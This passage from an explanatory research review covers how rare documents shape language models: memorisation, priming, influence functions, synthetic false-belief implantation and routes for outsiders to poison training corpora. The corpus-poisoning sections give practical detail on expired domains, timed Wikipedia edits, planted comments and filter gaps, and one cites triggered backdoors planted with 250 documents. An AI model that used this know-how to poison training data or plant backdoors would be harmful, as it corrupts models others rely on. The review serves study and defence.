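In the same training run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted correct answers to standard benchmark questions. Four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies by 19. The increases were small because the model forgot much of what it had learned from earlier copies.

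An author can hide a similar string in a published work as a copyright trap, to find out later whether a company trained a model on the work. Judging by Wei and colleagues' results, which didn't come from a test of traps, a single copy would be weak evidence at their scale and 64 copies would be very strong evidence. An author could also combine many weak results. Suppose a publisher plants 1,000 different strings once each and keeps another 1,000 unpublished for comparison. A familiarity rate of 55% would then be more than three standard errors above chance. However, the publisher would need the model's probabilities for each token, and the signal would be weaker in a larger training run.

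Deduplication makes repeated traps harder to use. Wei and colleagues added their texts as separate documents to a corpus that had already been deduplicated. On the open web, exact deduplication would reduce 64 identical pages to one, and the text would then be almost as hard to detect as one that had never been repeated.

A trap hidden inside otherwise different articles is more likely to survive deduplication. Two 1,000-word articles that share only a 50-word string have a MinHash similarity of about 0.02, so a pipeline that compares whole pages would keep both. But some developers also search for passages repeated across documents, which would remove the string and leave the articles. Making a trap long and repeating it exactly should help a model memorise it, but also makes it easier to find with such a search.

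Bordt and Pawelczyk tested a watermark that avoids this problem because it adds no visible string for deduplication to remove. During training, they added random noise to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of selected texts. They could then test whether the model's gradient on the clean version of a text aligned with the noise. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of texts without a watermark, the test flagged more than 1% of watermarked texts throughout training, and it worked better for texts that appeared late. Only someone who controls training can add the noise, so the method helps developers audit their own models but doesn't help an author who publishes a page.

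### Complex texts that models see once

Duan and colleagues also looked for natural documents that a model stored after seeing them once. They selected passages from early in training that didn't compress well and shared no run of 30 or more tokens with the other training text they checked. The models failed to memorise the vast majority of these. For the passages they did memorise, a model's output could move away from the original and then come close to it again thousands of updates later, apparently without the model seeing the passage again.

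The team suspected that the passages had remained in the weights, which would mean that a model can store a document without being able to recite it. They took a version of Pythia that couldn't reproduce certain passages but would do so later in training. They added a little random noise to its weights, recorded the output, and repeated this 200 times. The closest of the 200 outputs was often close to the original passage. This failed for passages that the model never memorised and for passages it hadn't yet seen. Sampling 200 answers from the unchanged model at each of four temperatures also failed.

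These hidden or "latent" memories don't conflict with the average results from Speck and Shepard or from *Hubble*, since a small minority of passages can persist while most fade. However, the models may have seen the passages more than once. Duan and colleagues print two examples, an automatic message from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system and a blogger's disclaimer about product claims. Both look like stock text that would appear elsewhere with small changes. The team's check for repeats would miss a version that differed every 20 tokens or so, and the model could keep learning the passage from such versions.

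### Removing a text and training again

Near-copies of this sort can have a large effect. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when a model never sees a passage that an earlier version could recite. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights in the style of GPT-2 and proceeded as follows:

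1. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document and gave the model the first 25. They recorded every passage for which it produced the other 25 exactly.
2. They deleted all exact occurrences of those passages from the training data.
3. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted passages word for word. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

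Many of the surviving passages had near-copies in the remaining data or shared shorter runs of text with other documents. Others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text they had designed to have no long overlap with six chosen passages. The models still learned to complete those passages, so a search for long exact matches can miss texts that together teach a model a passage.

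Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this work during pretraining. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, though none had appeared verbatim in its training data. The experiment changed 1.1 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, so it isn't evidence that a handful of near-copies would have the same effect.

These results make it difficult to attribute what a model has stored to a single document. Suppose two local newspapers print slightly different versions of the farmer's account of the fence, and either version is enough for a model to learn a particular sentence from the account. Removing one newspaper's page changes nothing, because the model still learns the sentence from the other. Each page therefore has zero counterfactual influence on the sentence, even though the model would not learn it if both pages were removed.

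When two versions of a page share a sentence, it is hard to tell which one a model learned it from. Training models on random subsets of the data, as Zhang and colleagues did, partly solves this problem, because some models see only one version. If a model trained on both, the sentence still can't be traced to either one alone. Similarly, a writer who sees a chatbot reproduce a paragraph can't conclude that the company trained on the original page, because the model may have learned the paragraph from quotations, reprints or several partial copies.

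A well-designed canary makes the source much easier to identify, since nobody else would have written its string. If other sites copy the page, the string still shows that the model learned from the author's text, but not from which copy.

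## Does a rare text change answers on other subjects?

A model can store a text, such as a story about a village fence, without changing its answers on other subjects. Experiments show that a text can also change answers on subjects it never mentions, but in most of these experiments the text made up a far larger share of the training data than a web page would in pretraining.

### The Outlandish experiment

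Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used a language model to write a set of 1,320 short texts called Outlandish. Each text contains one of twelve keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. Each keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories that range from plain true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to words in random order.

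The researchers inserted one text at a time into the training of an existing model, which took 1,320 runs for each setup. The text replaced one of the eight examples in each batch for 20 to 40 batches in a row. The other examples were either Wikipedia text or ordinary instructions with answers. The researchers tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Llama model with 7 billion.

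One of the texts claims that cold air builds up in the centre of hurricanes, which makes them popular gathering places, and that people there associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, the model was asked to complete other sentences about colour, such as "The color of polluted water is". It now sometimes described polluted water, sand and even human skin as vermilion, although the text doesn't mention the colour of any of them. In one completion, the model called polluted water a muddy brown but added that "it can also be vermilion".

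Sun and colleagues call this spread priming. They measure it with a set of test sentences on the keyword's theme:

priming score = average over test sentences of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

The memorisation score is the same ratio for the keyword in its original text. To see how the priming score works, suppose that training had these effects on the probability of "vermilion" (the numbers are invented):

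| Test sentence about | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 200 |
| Polluted water | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skin | 0.00002 | 0.006 | 300 |

The priming score would be 200, but the model would still call sand vermilion only once in 500 attempts. A high score therefore doesn't always mean users would notice a change, though Sun and colleagues confirmed that models produced the keywords more often as their probabilities rose.

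Priming was also mostly limited to the keyword's theme. A text about a colour had a much weaker effect on sentences about countries or jobs.

### Which texts spread

The researchers compared eight measurements taken before training with the priming that followed. These included the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on it. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context. The keyword tended to spread if this probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little priming above that. The same threshold appeared in all three model families.

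Differences between the keywords don't explain this result. All 110 texts about vermilion have the same test sentences and therefore the same "before" probabilities, so any difference in their scores has to come from the texts.

The size of the first update doesn't explain it either, because the push on the keyword is nearly the same whether its probability is 0.1 or 0.00001. But to bring that probability close to 1, the keyword's log probability has to rise by about 2.3 nats in the first case and 11.5 in the second. The model therefore has to change much more to finish learning the surprising text, and some of that change could affect other sentences.

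Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by following both scores through the first five updates. Priming rose along with memorisation in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. The researchers say they still don't know the mechanism.

They also spaced the exposures out to one every 20 batches. The link between surprise and priming was already clear after three exposures, which they take as a sign that training is easy to pollute. However, three exposures in 60 batches of eight examples is one example in 160. The same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be about 94 billion tokens.

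This was also further training of existing models, not pretraining from scratch, and the models were tested without a long stretch of later training in which the effect could fade. Speck and Shepard tested a single exposure during pretraining and detected no effect on other text. The Outlandish results show that a surprising text can affect answers on other subjects once a model has learned it, but one exposure in pretraining is usually not enough for the model to learn it.

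### Reducing the spread

Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming without stopping the model from learning the text. In the first, which they call "stepping stones", they introduce intermediate ideas before a very improbable keyword, so that the surprise is spread over several words. For example, a rewritten hurricane text might first mention a bright red pigment, which would make "vermilion" easier to predict.

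The researchers rewrote the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, to make them less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models. Simple rewording, or spelling out the logical consequences of the text, reduced priming less. The experiment is better evidence that surprise causes priming than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the surprise and then measured the effect. It isn't a perfect test, because the rewriting changed other things about the texts too.

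The second method discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM 2 this cut the median priming score by 96%, while memorisation stayed largely intact and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. The researchers found the method by accident, since earlier work had suggested keeping the largest changes. Memorisation and priming must therefore depend at least partly on different changes to the weights.

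### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Sun and colleagues started with a text and looked for its effects, whereas training-data attribution starts with a model's answer and looks for the documents that contributed to it. The usual method is the influence function, which uses gradients to estimate a document's effect without retraining the model. Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017.

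Suppose that training gave a document z slightly more weight. The effect on some measurement f, such as the log-probability of an answer, is approximately

influence of z on f = −(∇f)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

per unit of added weight. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the document's loss, so −∇L(z) is the direction in which the document pushes the weights.
- ∇f is the direction that makes the answer more likely.
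- H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the data resists a change.

A document therefore has a large influence on an answer if it pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely and that the rest of the corpus only weakly constrains. This is a mathematical version of the argument for rare documents.

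We can test the formula on a simple model that consists of one number, the average of 1,000 prices. The average minimises half the average squared error, so H is 1. If one price is $100 above the average, its influence on the average is 100. Deleting that price removes a weight of 1/1,000, so the formula gives a fall of $0.10 in the average. The actual fall is 100/999, or $0.1001.

The formula is harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has minimized the loss, but training usually stops before then. It also uses the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

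#### Early results in large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to estimate how much individual training passages affected the answers of models with up to 52 billion weights. Some passages had far more influence on an answer than others, but the total was spread over many passages, so typical answers didn't come from a handful of documents. In larger models, the most influential passages were more often related to the question by meaning than by shared wording. However, a passage had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the question and answer.

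A year later, Ruis and colleagues compared how models answer factual questions and simple mathematical reasoning questions in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question, and the answer often appeared in the most influential ones. For reasoning questions, a document that influenced one question tended to influence others of the same type, and the answers usually didn't appear in the most influential documents. The models seem to have learned methods from those documents rather than particular results.

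An author who publishes a fact found nowhere else can affect the answers to only a few questions, but little other text affects those answers. Explaining how to solve a type of problem can affect many more answers, though every other page that demonstrates the method influences them too.

#### How good are the estimates?

*Under the Influence* (2026) tests whether influence functions identify the right documents, and describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of them for pretraining. It separates the documents that have a particular property from those that don't, so the researchers know which documents could have taught the model that property and can check whether the scores identify them.

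Directly checking a text's effect by retraining takes many training runs, even at a tiny scale. *LoRIF* (2026) picked 50 of 1,024 training sequences and, for each one, trained a model on all the others. It repeated this with 50 random seeds because the randomness of training can hide the effect of a single deletion. This took 2,550 runs, including the models trained on all the data.

A test that takes less compute removes many examples at once. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 random halves of a small Wikipedia dataset. For each half, it adds up the estimated influence of the examples and compares the total with the loss of a model trained on that half. An attribution method can do well on this test by accurately estimating the total influence of large groups, so a good result doesn't mean that its score for any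 one document is accurate.

Redundancy makes attribution especially hard, because some effects appear only when researchers remove a whole group of similar documents. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar in a model with 67 million weights, acknowledges that its scores may miss such groups. Retraining supported the scores, but the paper warns that they may not predict how large an effect will be. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) builds corpora that differ in one property at a time, and finds that redundancy and distracting documents both make attribution worse. Scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores improved attribution.

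Influence scores are therefore useful for listing candidate documents, but they are not reliable measurements of how a single web page affected a commercial model. Redundancy may be less of a problem for truly rare documents, because they have no near-copies to distort the estimate.

### Implanting a false belief

Safety researchers have used new text to give models known false beliefs, so that they can test their methods on those models. "Belief" here means that the model behaves as if a claim were true. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues described one technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, in a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. A language model writes many articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them.

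In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep these beliefs go. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, then generated 40,000 documents consistent with it, about 20 million tokens. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used the mixture to train Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights that had already been through post-training.

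One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking about baking temperatures, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last. They also told the model it had been trained on something false, and had another model argue against the claim. A belief that affected only the answers to direct questions would fail most of these tests.

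Results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was:

| Type of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually held up |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Usually held up |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held up |
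| Claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny |

The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made little difference to implanted beliefs, perhaps because developers haven't trained such models to question their existing beliefs.

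The team also looked for signs of falsehood in the models' internal activations. In a smaller Llama model, a simple classifier could distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it failed for all the claims about events after the training data ended and for three of the five claims about earlier events. A model has seen little or no other text about recent events, so little or nothing in its training data contradicts the false documents.

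#### How many documents it took

With 500 documents, the false claims had little effect. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. For the least plausible claims, belief kept increasing with more documents. For the plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as writing new ones.

Variety in the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but made the model much more likely to apply a claim in other contexts. This fits the earlier evidence that varied wording helps a model use a fact. The documents' apparent authority hardly mattered. Replacing invented experts with famous ones, or removing names and institutions, made no difference, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some results. Other researchers found that models prefer reliable-looking sources.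 That preference may have had little effect here because it matters mainly when documents disagree, and these thousands of documents all supported the same claim.

These results are compatible with the Outlandish experiment, in which the most surprising texts spread furthest. That experiment measured priming, which is whether a word turns up in new places, rather than belief, which is whether a model relies on a claim instead of the truth. A model can start using "vermilion" in odd places without accepting any claim about hurricanes, so a surprising text may spread its vocabulary more easily than its message.

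### Side effects on unrelated subjects

Training on synthetic documents can also make a model bring up a claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model could then bring up the drug when a user asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. Such mentions became less common when the training data also included ordinary web pages, or when every synthetic document started with the same tag. The tag helped because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after it. Neither step greatly weakened the model's belief in the false claims. This side effect is probably much weaker in pretraining, where web pages are already mixed with trillions of tokens about other things.

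Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found a stranger side effect in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained models on synthetic documents describing an AI with a particular trait, such as promoting itself or caring a great deal about animal welfare. Then they asked the models whether unrelated things were real or fictional. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real before this training and 55% afterwards. For the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3% to 53%.

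Much of this seems to come from training on the documents after post-training. The researchers also trained the earlier base model on the same documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished model. In that combined model, Harry Potter's chance of being real was 25% and the Tyrell Corporation's was 18%. The new habit was also somewhat weaker, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Still, it suggests that the usual experiments overstate how much the same documents would disturb unrelated knowledge in pretraining.

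A model that accepts one false claim doesn't necessarily become more gullible about others. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 10,000 documents each, with a different false claim for each copy. They decoded the models' internal activations and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared much less often when a model dealt with its own implanted claim than with another false claim.

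In the researchers' main experiment, training on documents about some subjects did change how a model handled others. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with the relevant claim in a labelled slot before each document. They then put claims the model had never trained on into the slot. The original model treated such a claim as its own knowledge in 9% of its answers to simple questions. The figure was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model learned a pattern that the documents had in common, which no single document could have taught it.

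### Does it matter if a text is labelled as fiction?

Gwern suspects that fiction influences models less per token than nonfiction does. He reasons that a factual text helps a model predict many unrelated texts, while the "facts" in a Harry Potter novel help it predict only other texts about Harry Potter. Models learn to keep fictional facts separate from real ones, which is why chatbots don't tell people who are late for work to travel through connected fireplaces, as the wizards do.

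The 1% chance that Qwen gave Harry Potter before the extra training supports his view. But thousands of web pages call Harry Potter a fictional character, and those pages, rather than the novels' style, may keep the novels' claims separate. A fair test requires training models on the same claims with and without a label.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by beginning every synthetic document with a warning that it was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false, and another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's belief only in the most implausible claims. The model easily identified documents like these as untrustworthy when the researchers asked it directly.

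This also counts against Gwern's advice to label a wrong answer before quoting it, so that a model treats it as wrong from the start. These labels came before the claims, and they made little or no difference when the claims were plausible.

A different kind of label worked much better. The researchers turned the material into conversations, and in each one they told the model that the claims were false but that it must pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model didn't believe the claims. A similar instruction at the top of documents worked only partly.

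Slocum and colleagues suggest that when a training text includes an instruction to pretend, training changes how the model role-plays but not its ordinary answers. A warning that the text is false doesn't have this effect, because the model still has to predict the false sentences that follow, and nothing in the training data shows that they stop being true when the warning is absent. With Harry Potter, other pages show that the stories' claims don't hold in the real world.

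So Gwern is probably right that models can confine claims to a fictional setting, but a label isn't enough to make them do so. These experiments didn't train models on real novels, which differ in almost every sentence from a news article with a warning on top. An obscure satirical article written like ordinary news is much closer to what Slocum and colleagues tested. If no other page contradicts it, a model may learn its claims as facts despite a disclaimer.

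Fiction can also teach a model skills, not just claims. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an early Google language model, to find out what training on novels adds. It reports that fiction improved the model's ability to track people through a text, including who a pronoun refers to. This skill is also useful for nonfiction, such as biographies.

Gwern himself cites a case where fiction may have affected how a model talks about the real world. In Anthropic's work on influence functions, some of the passages most closely connected with an AI's answers came from science fiction. When those models were trained, there were few factual accounts of what an AI assistant would say about itself, so stories about AI were a larger share of the text on that subject than stories about wizards are of the text on how to get to work.

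## Can an outsider get text into a training corpus?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the texts to the training data themselves. An outsider has to place text where a developer will collect it, and the text then has to survive extraction, deduplication and filtering. Whether it reaches the training data is a separate question from how it affects the model.

Security researchers long concentrated on the effects of poisoned training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) noted that a vast literature assumed an attacker who could already change the data, and it described two ways to do so that were cheap and practical at the time.

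### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

Some image datasets are just lists of web addresses, with a caption or name for each image. Storing billions of pictures is expensive and can raise copyright problems, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses, sometimes years later. If a picture has changed in the meantime, the user trains on something the dataset's maintainers never saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this.

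An outsider can change what a training dataset contains by buying expired domains that it links to. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can buy it and choose what its URLs return. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and found that all of them linked to expired domains that were for sale. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images.

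The researchers bought a few domains from each dataset to see whether people still downloaded the images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only an error message. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested the effect of replacing images in its own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target pictures, it replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on this copy gave six of the ten pictures the label the attack was meant to produce.

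Language models are less exposed to this attack. Most of their web text comes from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so a later change to a page doesn't affect the stored copy.

Maintainers have partly fixed the problem for images. Six datasets now publish a hash of each image, and the most popular download program can check images against it. But harmless changes such as resizing also alter a hash. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would discard 62% of them. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional, and three datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

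### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Of the bad edits that Wikipedia's editors catch, they undo about half within five minutes. But a false edit can still reach a training corpus, because dataset builders use snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia. If the edit is in place when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live page a minute later.

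At the time of the study, the program copied English Wikipedia twice a month in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. They also found that about 32% of reversions in 18 months of public edit records took more than an hour. They made no edits, but estimated from these findings that an attacker could have altered at least 6.5% of the articles (not tokens) in a snapshot.

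For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict the timing more accurately.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody is likely to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, because its editing limits and bans would stop them first. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit would have ended up in the snapshot, which is about one in 15 on average. The chance is probably higher for an obscure article that few editors watch, and the rest of the corpus may contain little to contradict such an article.

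Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from short-lived edits. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time, which would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has since changed its snapshot system. It now provides snapshots monthly and directs users to newer exports. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, Wikimedia's planning page for this change, says the new system will make it possible to guarantee service levels. The new system may also make timed edits harder, but confirming this would require a new measurement.

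### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for the open OLMo 3 models, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could add text to those pages through public comment sections. The idea resembles a propaganda campaign by automated accounts, except that the comments are meant for web crawlers to collect.

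They estimated the chances with a method they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(inclusion) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to the pages that passed the previous step. The researchers measured them as follows:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4%.
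2. In their own copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with planted text averaging 37.5 words. The text extractor kept the planted text 71.9% of the time.
3. They ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, that is 5.5%.

The product is about 0.13%, or roughly one crawled page in 750.

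Most of these losses had little to do with the planted text. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, which the researchers don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment mostly passes or fails along with the page it appears on. That is probably also why the share of comments that survived did not rise significantly when the team had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise them using feedback from the filters.

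Text that visitors can see on a page doesn't always reach the corpus. Adverts also put outsiders' words on other people's sites, but Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl. Browsers load adverts after the page itself, and Common Crawl stores the page before they load. Even when the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, the extracted text contained nothing written by an advertiser.

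### How many comments would an attacker need?

Graf and colleagues compare their estimate with a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a triggered behaviour. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Allowing for a lower rate, Graf and colleagues estimate that it would take between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

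This number counts attempts on pages chosen at random from the crawl, more than 96% of which have no comments. Among pages with comments, the inclusion rate is about 4%, so the same calculation gives about 6,300 pages. On that basis, the attack looks easier than the headline figure suggests.

In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that don't show up in a stored page. Moderators may delete a comment before a crawler arrives, and a crawler may never return to the page.

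The researchers also note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But reaching 0.13% would require a planted comment on every page in the crawl that has a comment section, so the figure is an upper limit on this kind of attack rather than a likely result.

The 250-document comparison is also only arithmetic. Souly and colleagues wrote their documents to poison a model, whereas the pages here would be ordinary ones with one planted comment each. Nobody has shown that 250 such pages would have the same effect.

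For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. They used their own test copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, to confirm that a submitted comment could end up in the extracted text. Common Crawl may differ from the crawlers that AI companies run, and Dolma 3 is only one pipeline. The estimate makes this route plausible, but the rate for a commercial model could be several times higher or lower.

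### Websites that feed nonsense to crawlers

Some website owners who object to AI training already try to get bad text into training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools these owners use.

Two of the tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are crawler mazes, or tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless series of linked pages to waste its time. Nepenthes fills its pages using a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words followed the preceding ones in some real text. Short phrases look normal, but the sentences make no sense.

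The third tool, Poison Fountain, is a service that generates new code and technical writing for each request. Its output reads normally, but three annotators who examined a sample found at least one defect, such as broken logic or a made-up fact, in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents.

Crawlers do collect this material. The researchers checked eight addresses that people had disclosed as serving generated pages. Common Crawl had stored 564 different documents from three of them in the first half of 2026.

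At least one maze page has reached FineWeb. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in 2025, including 36 in two crawls whose FineWeb documents the researchers searched. They found one maze page among more than 443 million documents. This fits their own reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline, which kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, since 3% of 36 is about one.

The researchers also reproduced the C4 and DCLM pipelines. The share of documents that each one kept varied greatly:

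| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived Nepenthes maze pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

For comparison, the FineWeb pipeline kept 33% of ordinary English web pages and the C4 pipeline kept 47%.

Poison Fountain's code survived filtering at an even higher rate than its text. The pipeline for StarCoder2, an open family of models for programming, kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from the hosting site GitHub. Of the audited documents it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. StarCoder2's code comes from public repositories rather than web pages, so these figures apply only if someone uploads the code to one.

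### Do filters remove nonsense?

The argument about rare documents begins with the claim that nonsense drops out before or during training. These results support that claim for text that looks like nonsense. The three text pipelines removed at least 96% of Iocaine's pages, which consist mostly of titles, metadata and links.

With other kinds of nonsense, format matters more than meaning. The FineWeb pipeline kept 69% of the archived pages from a blogger's maze that also used a Markov chain. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one feature at a time. The pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages when their paragraphs ended in punctuation and 16.4% when they didn't, though the text was equally nonsensical in both cases.

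Poison Fountain's text shows the same problem. One rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of its removals. The filter wasn't checking for errors, and this rule removed an even larger share of the genuine documentation.

Learned classifiers were no better. DCLM's classifier would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl.

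Zhang and colleagues also tested poisoned examples from three published attacks that had changed models' behaviour. The examples passed the pipelines and individual filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean versions' rates.

Fluent nonsense can get past the filters without affecting a model. In 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, every defect the annotators confirmed appeared only once. Scattered errors like these should have much less effect than one error repeated consistently. Common Crawl also stored only 14 documents from the service's feed in six months. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the output, so its effect is unknown.

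The first step therefore needs narrower wording. Filters remove a lot of text that looks wrong, but they are poor at detecting plausible but false text.

Rewriting web pages with a language model, as some developers do, removes gibberish more effectively. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages with planted text. Random characters survived the rewriting in 1.2% of documents and a rare trigger string in 6.7%, but planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting that is meant to preserve a page's meaning will usually preserve its false claims too.

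### The attacker's dilemma

An attacker who wants many documents in a corpus can copy one text or write many different ones. Copying takes almost no effort, but deduplication removes most of the copies. Varied texts take more work to produce but are more likely to remain as separate documents.

The mazes illustrate the difference. The blogger's maze reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, with one page appearing at 13 of them. Common Crawl captured its pages 179 times but obtained only 55 different documents. The Nepenthes maze generated separate text for each address, so 495 of its 511 captures were different.

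Text is easy to vary if it doesn't have to mean anything. Spreading one claim is harder because every version has to support it, but language models have made this much easier, as Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents show. Varied wording helps the documents avoid deduplication and also helps a model use what it learns from them.

The dilemma is weaker for short planted passages because they can survive page-level deduplication, as copyright traps can. Removing duplicate documents did not change Graf and colleagues' results.

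Varied poison is also harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues considered searching the web for distinctive strings from Poison Fountain to see how far its output had spread. They concluded this wouldn't work because the service didn't repeat its fabrications. The strings that did recur were ordinary material from its sources, such as licence text and real names.

### Defences and their cost to honest authors

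Official advice focuses heavily on provenance, meaning where data came from and who has changed it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from US security agencies, including the FBI, and international partners. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the guidance recommends provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication for datasets from other organisations.

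A signature can show that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues add that a general web crawl has no trusted original to compare it with and no curator who can spot malicious edits.

Developers can still block sites they know are bad. Li and colleagues removed about 5% of their unique pages using lists of spam and adult sites. Zhang and colleagues suggest also using the online communities where people disclose poisoning tools, since posts there had revealed all three addresses that Common Crawl captured. If the lists are accurate, blocking these sites excludes almost no text by honest authors.

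Favouring sites with an established reputation does much more harm to writers such as a farmer with a new blog, because the blog has no reputation yet. Carlini and colleagues mention a stricter option for image datasets, which is to trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The same rule for text would remove any fact that only one person had recorded, however accurate the record.

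Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text of a page, then either removing them or filtering them more strictly. This keeps the author's text, but removing all comments would also discard some rare and useful information, such as a correction from someone who was present at the event described. Another proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as higher risk, which would also count against honest corrections that arrive late.

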